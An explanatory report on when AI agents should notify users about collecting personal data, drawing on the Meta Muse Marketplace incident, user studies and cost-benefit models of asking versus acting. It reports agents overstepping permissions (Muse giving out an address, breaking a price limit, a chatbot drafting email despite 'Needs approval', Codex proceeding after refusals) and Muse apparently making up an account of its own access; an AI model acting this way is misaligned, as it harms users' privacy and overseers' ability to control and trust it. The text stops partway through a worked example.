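# When AI agents should tell users about data collection: before, during or after a task

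## What an agent collects and when its user can be told

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task by using websites, files, apps or other tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a prompt and waits for the next one, an agent repeatedly takes a step, checks the result and picks another step, often while its user is busy elsewhere. Consumer versions spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, an agent that reads its user's email, books travel, fills in forms and pays by card, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. OpenAI followed with always-on helpers called dots. These tasks need personal data, so an agent's designers have to decide whether to tell the user about each access before, during or after it. Asking beforehand gives the user control but interrupts the work, and telling them afterwards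 avoids the interruption but leaves them with less control.

### The Muse address case

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse struck a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and didn't know about the visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left.

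At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, and *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) left the question open. It later emerged that Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), this standing rule, which decides a whole class of later actions in advance, covered a reply template that included the address. Robb had assumed that Muse would check again before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Both accounts can be true, because Robb gave permission once without picturing this use of it and heard nothing more until the buyer was at the door.

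In a second mishap, Muse apparently told a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum Robb had set. Meta acknowledged the error. This time the agent broke an instruction, whereas it had shared the address under a permission that Robb had misunderstood. Asking Robb just before sending either message could have caught the problem. This is one user's experience, and it doesn't show how common such disclosures are.

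### How data reaches an agent

Agents that work through a browser read a page either as a screenshot or as the page's underlying code. A screenshot captures everything on display, including things unrelated to the task. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the code may contain sensitive text that never appears on the rendered page, so a user who watches every step still may not see everything the agent reads.

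An agent can collect a lot of sensitive information in a single session. Zhang and colleagues built PrivWeb, an add-on that filters personal data before a web agent receives it, and tested it by running agents on 100 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and work. The experimenters used their own laptops and supplied real account details when a task required them. Over 107 sessions, which averaged 19 steps, human annotators marked 2,189 pieces of sensitive information, counting repeats within a task only once. That is about twenty per session, or roughly one per step, so an agent that asked permission for each piece would ask its user about twenty questions in one session.

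Agents also collect data without visiting web pages. A desktop agent reads files in folders that the user has opened to it. Agents reach email, calendars and shops through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. An agent can need approval to reach a data source by one route but not by another. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, but its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, went into Gmail without asking.

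Users also produce data they may not be aware of. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists the options a user hovers over, the text a user deletes before sending a prompt, and the user's location. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a writing assistant helps with an email about a raise, and by default it keeps a deleted sentence about treatment costs and a record of a 42-second pause on the salary line. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading its user's messages also reads what friends and family wrote, whether or not they agreed to it.

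### Who receives the data

It helps to distinguish between the agent reading something, its provider receiving it, and a third party receiving it. With a cloud agent, the first two are nearly the same event. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026), so whatever it reads is already on Meta's computers. Software on the user's device can separate the two. PrivWeb, for example, uses a small local language model to remove personal details from a page before the agent receives it.

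Suppose a cloud agent asks, "May I send your passport number to the airline?" The user can still keep the number from the airline, but the provider already has it. For the user to keep it from the provider too, the agent would have to ask before opening the file. Only one of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed addressed the worry that private data reaches the provider's servers.

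Providers then keep data for varying periods, even in modes whose names suggest they don't. Kochar and colleagues found that Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. Providers may also keep their own records when outside sites respect a user's request not to be logged. In another of their demonstrations, an agent researches a phone across eight technology publishers and passes on such a request. The publishers that honour it stop logging, but the provider's log of every call stays basically the same.

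Third parties can form a chain, and the user typically knows only the first link. Kochar and colleagues trace a booking in which the user's agent reads a calendar and hands the job to a travel company's agent. That second agent calls a booking system and passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent.

### The moments at which a user can learn of it

Much of the vocabulary for the timing of privacy notices predates these agents. *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Florian Schaub and colleagues, 2015) classifies notices by timing, channel, modality and control. It lists six options for timing: at setup, just in time, context-dependent (triggered by the user's situation), periodic, persistent (an indicator visible for as long as a practice continues) and on demand. Under control, it distinguishes blocking notices, which require a response before the user can continue, from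 non-blocking ones, and adds a "decoupled" option in which the choice is presented separately from the notice.

Agents need a slightly different list because the user may be absent when the data moves. A standing rule corresponds roughly to a notice at setup. A pre-action confirmation is a question the user must answer before a particular step, and it corresponds roughly to a just-in-time notice. A live alert shows while the agent is accessing data, much like the persistent indicator. An after-the-fact notice is a message about an access that has already happened. It has no exact counterpart among the six, though the periodic notice comes close. A log is a stored record of what the agent accessed and did, and a user who consults it gets notice on demand.

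For example, a traveller asks an agent to book a weekend away. The agent searches the traveller's inbox for the dates, opens a passport scan in a folder and retrieves a saved card number. It sends the passport details to the airline, the name and dates to the hotel, and the card number to whoever takes payment.

| Moment | What the traveller sees | What the traveller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | A settings page, perhaps months earlier: inbox "allow", passport "ask", card "ask" | Prevent a whole class of accesses |
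| Pre-action confirmation | A question before the airline's form goes off: send the passport number, yes or no? | Prevent this one disclosure |
| Live alert | A marker on the passport scan while the agent has it open | Stop the next step; prevent the access itself only if the alert pauses the agent first |
| After-the-fact notice | A message with the itinerary, listing the emails the agent read and the details it sent | Correct mistakes, request deletion, change the rule for next time |
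| Log | A dated entry for each email, file and form | Know what happened, and point to it in a complaint |

The standing rule covers the most cases, and the traveller knows least about each case when setting it. It can also be hard to find out what the rule already is. Kochar and colleagues audited the documentation of 30 AI products in October 2026 and found that it stated the default for only 40% of the settings and actions. A rule also doesn't always do what its label suggests. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, it offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

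A pre-action confirmation protects only the step it precedes. Muse requires approval for each purchase, even when the user has connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Robb's address went out through Marketplace messages, where the standing rule had already removed the confirmation. The traveller would get a prompt before the agent buys the ticket, but possibly none before it sends the passport number.

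Live alerts depend on someone watching and on software recognising sensitive data. PrivWeb highlights a sensitive item for about three seconds. Its local model took 6.4 seconds on average to check a page and averaged 75.4% accuracy, with 100% on financial information and 72.5% on the category "ID", which presumably includes passport numbers. At those rates, it would reliably flag the traveller's card but sometimes miss the passport. An alert that does not pause the agent can also come too late, in effect telling the user after the data has been collected. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in its whole transaction history in under a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

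How much a user can undo afterwards depends on who holds the data. The traveller can change a hotel date, cancel a refundable fare and ask the provider to delete its copy. OpenAI accepts requests to delete personal information, but switching off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT does not erase what the agent has already received. The airline and the hotel also have their own copies. In Robb's case, a stranger received an address and cannot be made to forget it.

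A log mostly just informs the user, but this is useful because an agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without permission. Meta replied that such access is entirely opt-in. The developer Manton Reece wrote code to test this and found that macOS blocked it from the Messages database unless the user had granted Full Disk Access. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) concluded that Muse had made up its initial explanation of how it read the notifications, and that it was now very hard to work out what had really happened. A reliable record, written by the system as events occurred, might have settled the matter. However, a list of every email and file an agent opened is itself personal data. Kochar and colleagues would keep such a record only as far as the task requires,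 unless the user prefers otherwise, which is in tension with keeping it for later scrutiny.

### Notice, consent and who has to wait

Notice means telling a person something, and consent means the person agrees to it. They are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same box on a screen. A confirmation before an action combines both. A live alert with no buttons gives only notice, as does an email that arrives after the booking. In Robb's case, there was consent on file but no notice of the particular act. The distinction also matters legally, since US privacy law relies on notice and choice, while most other countries start from opt-in consent.

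Whether a notice blocks the agent is separate from whether it offers the user a choice. A box that halts the agent until the user clicks "OK" offers no choice, so it obtains no meaningful consent. A side panel that lets the agent carry on can still contain a working control. PrivWeb pauses the agent and requires the user to choose "Allow" or "Deny" for financial information, ID, online identity and email. It shows names, addresses, phone numbers and health information in a panel without pausing, so it would not have stopped for the home address that Muse gave away.

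It would still have had some protection, because PrivWeb withholds every sensitive item it detects unless the user releases it. How an agent treats silence can matter as much as whether it waits for an answer. A non-blocking notice protects data about as well as a blocking one if the agent treats silence as refusal, though some tasks will then fail because a detail is missing. If the agent treats silence as consent, a non-blocking notice only informs the user.

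Kochar and colleagues built a travel-booking demonstration that shows the difference. Their agent searches for flights, holds a hotel room, buys a non-refundable ticket and sends passport details to the airline. The platform also adds fare tracking and a newsletter subscription that the user did not request. If the platform's defaults count as the user's consent, four of these six actions run without approval. Otherwise, the agent must ask before doing anything the user has not expressly allowed, and it declines the action if the user is away. A traveller who returns after an hour would then have no unwanted newsletter and their passport details would not have been shared, but the agent may well not have bought the ticket.

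## What users say about timing in interviews and surveys

Researchers have asked several hundred people how they want to supervise AI agents and control what happens to their data. Most studies recruited people who already use agents, many of them professional programmers. Few studies asked directly when a notice about data should appear, so much of the evidence on timing comes from what people said about supervising agents in general.

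### Reasons for telling users before, during or after

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 Chinese users of AI agents before building PrivWeb. Fourteen were men, and 11 held a master's degree or a doctorate. The researchers recruited through posters on WeChat and RedNote and used a screening survey to check which agents people had used and for how long. They asked about the timing and content of notices and how users should respond to them.

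Participants generally wanted the agent to notify them before or after a task, not interrupt them during it. Those who chose a notice beforehand mostly said they didn't want to be disturbed later. One added that an advance notice could explain the process in detail. Another thought a notice afterwards would be useless, apparently because the user would already have seen the agent at work.

Those who preferred to hear afterwards mostly valued the notice as a record or for compliance. One of them said it would also help with deleting data, and wanted the agent, once it finished, to list the categories of data it had collected. The participant who wanted a record expected to overlook the notice when it came. A record can still settle a dispute months later if nobody reads it on the day it arrives, but a user who never opens the notice won't know there is anything to delete.

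One participant objected to notices during the task because they interrupt it. Another, who cared about efficiency, expected real-time notices to slow the system down, and PrivWeb's slow page checks give that worry some basis. But another participant said the system must show an alert and require a confirmation when a user enters a sensitive context. Someone else wanted the agent to ask before using data and to let the user revise their preferences afterwards.

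The interviews show what people hope to get from notice before or after a task, but not which was more popular, because Zhang and colleagues do not say how many participants held each view. Many participants also had no clear idea what agents collect or share, so they could mostly only guess what a notice would contain. One said they would never read the documentation.

### How developers say they handle permission requests

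Coding agents ask for permission to run commands, change files or reach outside resources, so developers have more practice than most people at answering such questions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They asked about permission requests only if respondents had noticed an agent making one or weren't sure whether they had, which left 107 people.

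| What respondents said | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer a question each time | 22.4% |
| They would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| They set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| They intervene while the agent works | 69.2% |
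| They check the result afterwards | 52.3% |
| They let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| They want persistent information or audit logs | 57.9% |

The developers surveyed could choose several answers, and the overlap means that at least a fifth of them both intervene during the work and check the result afterwards. Seven in ten said they watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and about a third said they step back once an agent has proved reliable.

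Most of this supervision is meant to catch bad code, not to protect data. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only permission. This makes sense if they are worried about broken code, because an agent that can only read can't delete anything, but reading is the step that matters for privacy. Only 26.2% said they watch which files the agent reads, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed.

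The developers made an exception for sensitive data, and 58.9% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information. One interviewee who was firm about this decided what to share before giving the agent any task. Once a project seemed safe to share, this person worried less about what the agent did with it. This decision comes even earlier than a permission request, but deciding this early only works if the user knows what is in the folder.

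Interviewees often complained about the number of requests. One who read and approved them by hand called it exhausting, and another said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A developer who was quite concerned about permissions at first stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar ones. Deadlines had the same effect. With three hours left to deliver something, one interviewee would read nothing and just test the result. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a permission system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. A system that did could give the agent permissions its user never meant to grant.

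Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from doing what the user objected to. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and carried on with the work, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected their refusals. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, which is harmless if the new route avoids the data the user wanted to protect. But if the user wants to keep the agent away from all their passwords and the agent treats the refusal as covering only one file, the user lacks control even though the agent asked at the right time.

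### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. The study found four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control** means setting limits before handing over a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
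- **Co-planning** means agreeing on a plan with the agent and breaking the task into small pieces before it starts.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent's actions or its stated reasoning, and stepping in when something goes wrong.
- **Post hoc review** means checking and correcting the result.

Participants talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards and rarely monitored it in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because participants gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. Intervening could also fail. One developer gave the right context to an agent that had gone off track, but it did not recover, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

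This seems at odds with the 69.2% in Salerno and colleagues' survey who intervene during the work. One reason may be that the survey question covered anyone who interrupts, redirects or stops an agent when necessary, which a person can do without watching closely. The survey also took place about a year later, when agents were taking on longer tasks. Seventeen people, most of them at one company, are too few to establish how common monitoring is.

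The before, during and after structure comes partly from the interviews, because the interviewer asked what developers did at each stage. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the structure a useful way to organise the findings. They add that participants separated co-planning from monitoring without prompting.

A preference for checking afterwards may not carry over to personal data because of the shortcuts developers used for review. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Someone can usually fix a missed bug later, but these shortcuts are much worse at catching unwanted data access. A program can pass all its tests after the agent has read a file of customer records, and the finished code may show no sign of it. Some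 of the developers worried about this, and one wondered what happened to all the data going into the models.

### Apple's study of a simulated agent

Bookings and purchases are closer to what consumer agents do. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Apple employees to use a browser agent either to book a holiday rental or to shop online. A researcher in another room secretly played the agent, moving the mouse and typing in response to the participant's commands. Participants could watch every step and press a button to interrupt. Some tasks went smoothly, and in others the agent got stuck, chose the wrong option, made a payment or tried to contact a person.

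Participants said the agent's actions should always be visible on the screen. They generally agreed that in real life they wouldn't watch closely, because using the agent would then save them little time. An engineer wanted the option of hearing nothing until the agent had finished, and participants who planned to do other work meanwhile preferred a short summary at the end. The screen would then mostly provide reassurance, or a way to check what was happening if a problem came up. Another engineer pointed out that an interrupt button is not enough if the user isn't looking.

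Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as paying for something they couldn't cancel. When the simulated agent was about to start a voice call with a customer representative, one participant found it a bit scary and would have expected it to ask first. The size of the risk mattered too. An engineer thought people would let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over larger purchases.

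One engineer wanted the agent to log in, add a payment method and say nothing until just before the final click. That would prevent an unwanted purchase, but by then the agent would already have used the account and the card. Another engineer wanted the agent to show a plan beforehand that marked the risky steps, including logging in, paying or changing personal information, so that the user could approve them. This would give more protection.

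For data access, participants wanted to set limits at the start and have the agent ask again if it needed more. One compared this to installing an app, which has to ask for access to folders and contacts. A designer wanted to ban the agent from opening a health app, and a product manager wanted it to get separate approval before turning on the microphone. Another participant suggested marking on the screen which windows the agent must not touch. These requests correspond to a standing rule, a pre-action confirmation and something like a live alert. They all came from a single group of 20 people discussing the same kind of agent.

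Some participants suggested that the agent could detect whether its user was paying attention. If the user was away, it would make low-risk decisions alone and report them later. For risky steps, such as contacting other people, these participants wanted it to hand control back even if the user was away.

### How far to trust these answers

Interviews and surveys are good for learning why people want something and what they won't accept. A usage log can show that someone clicked "allow", but not whether they agreed, misread the question or were in a hurry. Self-reports are much weaker evidence of how carefully people behave. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said in answer to another question that they pay close attention to permissions. The same 107 people answered both questions, so the wording alone may explain the gap of more than 20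 points.

People also like to appear careful, especially at work. Cheng and colleagues warn that recruiting inside their own company may have encouraged socially desirable answers. Interviewers can reduce this by making carelessness easier to admit. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 people about times when they accepted an AI assistant's output without fully considering it, and told them there were no right or wrong answers.

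Unflattering answers are more believable because people have little reason to invent them. The 20.6% who admit to approving by default are probably a minimum, and Salerno and colleagues say the same about the 33.6% who say they have become less careful. For comparison, they cite a report that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though. The PrivWeb interviewee who expected to overlook a later notice is also fairly believable, but this is one person's prediction rather than measured behavior.

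The studies also drew on a narrow range of people. The PrivWeb interviewees were highly educated, the Apple participants were engineers, designers and product managers, and the other two studies covered software practitioners. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people who understand agents less well to find oversight harder. Someone like Matt Robb, who let an agent sell a keyboard, may never have seen a coding agent's permission request. The studies can therefore suggest which options to offer such a person, but they can't be used to estimate how many people would choose each one.

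### Wanting control without interruptions

People who ask for more control and fewer interruptions sometimes contradict themselves. The developer who insisted on reading every request but found it exhausting had two wishes about the same requests, and no choice of timing could satisfy both. But the wishes often concern different data. One PrivWeb interviewee objected to interruptions and didn't want to supervise the login process, but wanted to monitor every screenshot the agent took. Another wouldn't want to "micromanage every single step". An agent could satisfy both people by asking about only a few things.

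A traveller booking a weekend away might want a say over only their passport number and card, and be happy for the agent to use everything else for the booking. The agent would then need to ask two questions instead of the twenty or so that an average PrivWeb session would have required, and the traveller would still have as much control as they wanted.

For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 205 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants imagined training a personal assistant of the future and decided which data it could share with which apps. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the results, lists the four possible answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. Participants could therefore set a standing rule for some data and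 choose to be asked next time about the rest.

Wu and colleagues found that people's decisions depended on the data and the context, but that each person was fairly consistent within a context. The same person might let one app have their location and refuse it to another. A single rule for location would therefore sometimes be wrong, so the agent also has to consider who will receive the data and why. Within a context, an agent could learn from a person's earlier answers instead of asking again. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That would remove many questions, but the model would still get about one decision in seven wrong, which is a high error rate for data as sensitive as a passport.

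Even when the two wishes are compatible, users can find it hard to turn them into settings. Participants in this survey often gave the assistant too much or too little access. Robb had made a similar mistake with "Allow Always". Users who want the agent to ask about a few things and stay silent about the rest must first decide which few, usually before seeing what the agent will do.

People may have different preferences about older data. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 people in the United States nine ideas for AI agents that would manage their privacy for them. The three most popular ideas all dealt with data that people had already shared, for example by cleaning up their history across apps. This does not necessarily support acting afterwards in a new task, because these agents would clear up traces left over many years, whereas a booking agent is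 about to create new ones. A person could want help deleting old photos and still expect an agent to ask before sending their passport number to an airline.

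## Calculating when a check is worth its cost

One way to choose the few things an agent should ask about is to compare the burden each question puts on the user with the trouble it is likely to save them. Researchers worked out how to do this long before today's agents existed, and the arithmetic is simple. It is harder to apply to personal data because nobody knows the numbers very well, and some of the models are built on the assumption that a mistake can be undone.

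### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut read it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it went ahead, asked the user, or did nothing.

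The rule for choosing is to take the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. Each option has two possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't. If w is the probability that the user wants it, then:

```
expected utility of acting = w × (utility of acting when the user wants it)
                           + (1 − w) × (utility of acting when the user does not)
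```

The same formula gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing. Suppose an agent could send the user's passport number to a travel site, with these invented utilities on Horvitz's scale of 0 to 1:

| Option | User wants the number sent | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

Asking scores slightly below the best option in each column because it bothers the user. With these numbers, the agent should do nothing if w is below 33%, ask if w is between 33% and 89%, and send the number without asking if w is above 89%. If the user is busy and both scores for asking fall by 0.1, the agent should ask only if w is between 50% and 78%, so it asks less often and sends more without approval. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also bothers a busy user more, which pushes the threshold for acting back up.

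LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with them first. But the program had already read the message by the time it asked, so its question could only spare the user an unwanted calendar window.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reasoning to agents built on language models. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts. The agent therefore doesn't ask a question when no answer could change its choice, even if it is unsure what the user wants.

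The researchers tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The scoring rewarded correct guesses and suitable purchases, so asking for permission to share data did not improve the agent's score. A designer would have to make the score account for the harm of an unwanted disclosure.

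The agent also estimates the probabilities itself, which is a weakness in cases like Matt Robb's. An agent that took Robb's "Allow Always" as near-certain permission would have calculated that asking about the home address had almost no value.

### A test for a single prompt

For one privacy prompt, the choice between acting and asking comes down to a single line. This version is a simplified illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers. The agent should ask if

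```
p × d × H > c
```

Here p is the probability that the access is unwanted, d is the probability that the user notices this and refuses, H is the harm if the access goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking. H and c must be measured in the same unit, such as the user's time.

Suppose p is 1%, d is 0.5, and an unwanted access would take the user three hours, or 10,800 seconds, to sort out. Then the prompt saves the user an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,800 = 54 seconds. If it takes ten seconds to read and answer, the agent should ask.

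The result depends heavily on p, and 1% may be too high for a single access. PrivWeb's test sessions had about twenty sensitive items each. If each item had an independent 1% chance of being unwanted, about 18% of sessions would include an unwanted access. If p is one in 10,000, the prompt is worth only about half a second. A ten-second prompt breaks even when about one access in 540 is unwanted. The value of d matters just as much, and researchers have to measure it by watching how people answer real prompts. A user who approves by habit and catches only one bad request in twenty gets 5.4 seconds of value from the original prompt instead of 54.

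*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) uses similar arithmetic to defend people who ignore security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that always prevents it should take each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day. Herley estimated that if users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses to spot phishing, their time would cost about 100 times as much as all phishing losses.

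Herley's argument applies to privacy prompts in that everyone spends time on them and few people benefit. But it relies partly on banks refunding most stolen money, which keeps the victim's loss small, and there is no equivalent remedy once someone's home address has been disclosed.

The same test works for a notice given afterward if d is the probability that the user reads the notice multiplied by the share of the harm they can still reverse. The table assumes that p is 1%, that users catch half of unwanted requests beforehand, and that they read half of later notices. These numbers are invented, as are the harms and reversible shares.

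| Unwanted event | Harm | Share still reversible | Value of a prompt beforehand | Value of a notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address goes to a stranger | 3 hours | 0% | 54 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Passport details go to a site that deletes them on request | 3 hours | 50% | 54 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Agent subscribes the user to a newsletter | 10 minutes | 90% | 3 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

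For the newsletter, a five-second question isn't worth asking, but a line in the final summary that takes two seconds to read is worth including. For the home address, a later notice has no value under these assumptions, even if every user reads it. But a later notice can prevent more harm than a prompt if users approve prompts by habit, read summaries carefully, and can reverse most of the damage.

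The harm, H, is the hardest number to estimate. Replacing a card might take three hours, but there is no obvious way to convert a stranger showing up at the user's door into hours. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that people who disclose data online can't know the probability of later harm, because the risk changes every time a company shares the data, sells it or is hacked. The companies also don't bear all the harm, which gives them a reason to use and trade too much data. An agent's provider has a similar reason to set H low when it decides which kinds of access the agent should ask about. Because of this uncertainty, the test is better for ranking requests than for setting an exact cutoff. It can show that asking about a passport number matters more than asking about a newsletter, even if nobody knows the exact harm of either.

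### What a question costs

The time a user spends reading a prompt is only part of c. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) separate the costs of notifying a person, taking up their time to answer, and delaying the task. In their model, several agents share one person, who is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

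Delay can easily be the largest of these burdens. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of being available in any given minute, so a question waits ten minutes on average. If the user minds a minute of delay a tenth as much as a minute of their own effort, the wait is as bad as 60 seconds of effort. Reading and answering the question takes another ten seconds, which brings the total to 70, so the prompt worth 54 seconds is no longer worth sending. But if the agent has ten minutes of other work to do in the meantime, the question causes no delay and the prompt is worth sending again.

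Wang and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier. An agent booking a weekend away could ask whether it may send the user's passport number as soon as it knows the airline will want it, then compare hotels while it waits. The number stays protected as long as the agent waits for an answer before sending it.

In this model, searching the user's records uses computing resources and the agent's time, and a successful search spares the user a question. The examples include preferences stored in someone's emails, calendar or notes. But the search itself accesses personal data. An agent that reads a year of email to find out whether its user prefers aisle seats collects a lot of personal data to avoid one short question. The model would need to include a privacy penalty for each search, and with a high enough penalty the agent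 would ask first.

Questions also differ in how much effort they take to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an agent an interruption budget, a cap on how many questions it can ask. It also calculates a separate attention cost based on how demanding and how well justified each question is. "Send your passport number to the airline?" is easier to answer than a request to review everything in a folder. Even a short question can take more of the user's time than the seconds it is on screen, because the user then has to get back into what they were doing.

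One prompt can also make another less effective. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) argues that needless prompts use up attention that people need for the important ones. Suppose an extra question about hotel preferences lowers the chance that a user catches an unwanted passport request from 50% to 40%. With p at 1% and H at three hours, the user loses another 10.8 seconds on average, on top of the time spent answering the hotel question. An agent that tests each prompt separately will miss this loss and ask too often.

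### Choosing checkpoints in a longer task

An agent's steps also depend on one another, so if it picks the wrong dates early on, the hotel and the restaurant will be wrong too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for deciding where to put checks in such a task. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for jobs such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One also would rather do the whole job alone than approve each step.

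The participants mostly handled mistakes in the same way. They **confirmed** whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went back through the steps to **diagnose** where it first went wrong, **corrected** the agent's instructions, and had it **redo** the work from there. The model calculates how long this takes on average for each possible set of checkpoints and picks the fastest. In slightly shortened notation, the formula is:

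```
T[i,j] = confirm(j)
       + P(i,j) × V(j)
       + Σ F(i,m) × [ diagnose(i+1…m) + correct(m) + redo(m…j) + V(m−1) ]
         (sum over m from i+1 to j)
```

The symbols mean:

- **i** is the last step the user has verified, with 0 for the start of the task. **j** is the step after which the next check comes, and **N** is the last step.
- **T[i,j]** is the expected time from step i to the end of the task if the next check comes after step j.
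- **confirm(j)** is the time the user needs to check whether the work is right after step j.
- **P(i,j)** is the probability that every step from i+1 to j is right. If the agent gets step k right with probability a(k), this is a(i+1) × … × a(j).
- **m** is the first wrong step.
- **F(i,m)** is the probability that the first mistake after step i comes at step m, which is a(i+1) × … × a(m−1) × (1 − a(m)).
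- **diagnose(i+1…m)** is the time the user needs to inspect each step from i+1 until they find the mistake.
- **correct(m)** is the time the user needs to explain what went wrong.
- **redo(m…j)** is the time the agent needs to repeat steps m to j.
- **V(j)** is the expected time remaining from verified step j if every later check is in the best place. It is the smallest value of T[j,k] over all later steps k, and V(N) is 0.
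- **V(m−1)** is the same quantity for the last correct step before the mistake.

The user always spends time on the check. If everything is right, they continue from step j. If something is wrong, they spend more time finding and fixing it, wait for the agent to repeat the work, and continue from the last correct step.

The program works backward from the end because it needs to know the best later checkpoints before it can compare earlier ones. After step N−1, the only option is to check at N. After step N−2, the next check can come at N−1 or N, and the program keeps whichever takes less time. It continues until it reaches the start. If the first step after i is wrong, the user returns to i, so V(i) appears on both sides of the equation and has to be solved for. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when they choose checkpoints, because the user has to correct every mistake wherever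 the checks are.

The best schedule depends strongly on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model's schedule had checks at nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, the schedule had a check only at the end. When some steps were less reliable than others, the schedule had more checks around the less reliable ones.

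### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.8. Confirming takes one unit of time, inspecting a step takes one unit, and redoing a step takes r units. This example leaves out correction time.

Once the user has verified step one, only the final check remains. There is a 0.2 chance that step two is wrong, in which case the user inspects it, the agent redoes it, and the user checks again:

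```
V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + r + V(1)),  so  V(1) = 1.5 + 0.25r
```

If the user checks after step one as well as at the end, the expected time for the whole task is:

```
V(0) = 1 + 0.8 × V(1) + 0.2 × (1 + r + V(0)),  so  V(0) = 3 + 0.5r
```

If the user checks only at the end, there are two ways to find a mistake. With probability 0.2, step one was wrong and the agent must redo both steps. With probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, step one was right and step two was wrong:

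```
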